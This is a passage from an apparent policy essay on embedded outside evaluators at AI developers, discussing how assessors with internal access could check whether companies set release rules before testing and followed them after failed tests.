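A published entry is still the company's own account. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check whether the rule came before the result and whether the company followed it. By late 2026, two developers had let such evaluators in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

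Unlike readers of a system card, these assessors could keep a dated copy of the decision rule, see the results as they arrive and compare both with what the leadership did. They could then publish a single sentence, such as "The company set this rule before the test and followed it", without revealing anything confidential. Where a company has redacted its threshold, such a sentence would be much better than nothing.

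Whether assessors can do so in practice depends on what their access covers. An assessor who has agreed to examine only a model's behaviour may learn a great deal about the model without seeing the minutes of a launch meeting. Companies should therefore include release decisions in the scope, and assessors should say publicly when those decisions are excluded. Assessors are also in a weaker position than bank examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers. Assessors are there by agreement and might soften a report to keep their access.

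Even an assessor with full access can't observe what a company would have done with a different result. If the invented company passes its test and launches, it has done what it would have done if the head of product had been ignoring the test. An assessor would learn more from a series of decisions, especially those that followed failed tests. Suppose a company has recorded ten results over two years, and three missed their limits. If it delayed or changed the product all three times, the results are probably affecting its decisions. If it launched on schedule every time with a new explanation, the assessor should say so, however good the tests were.
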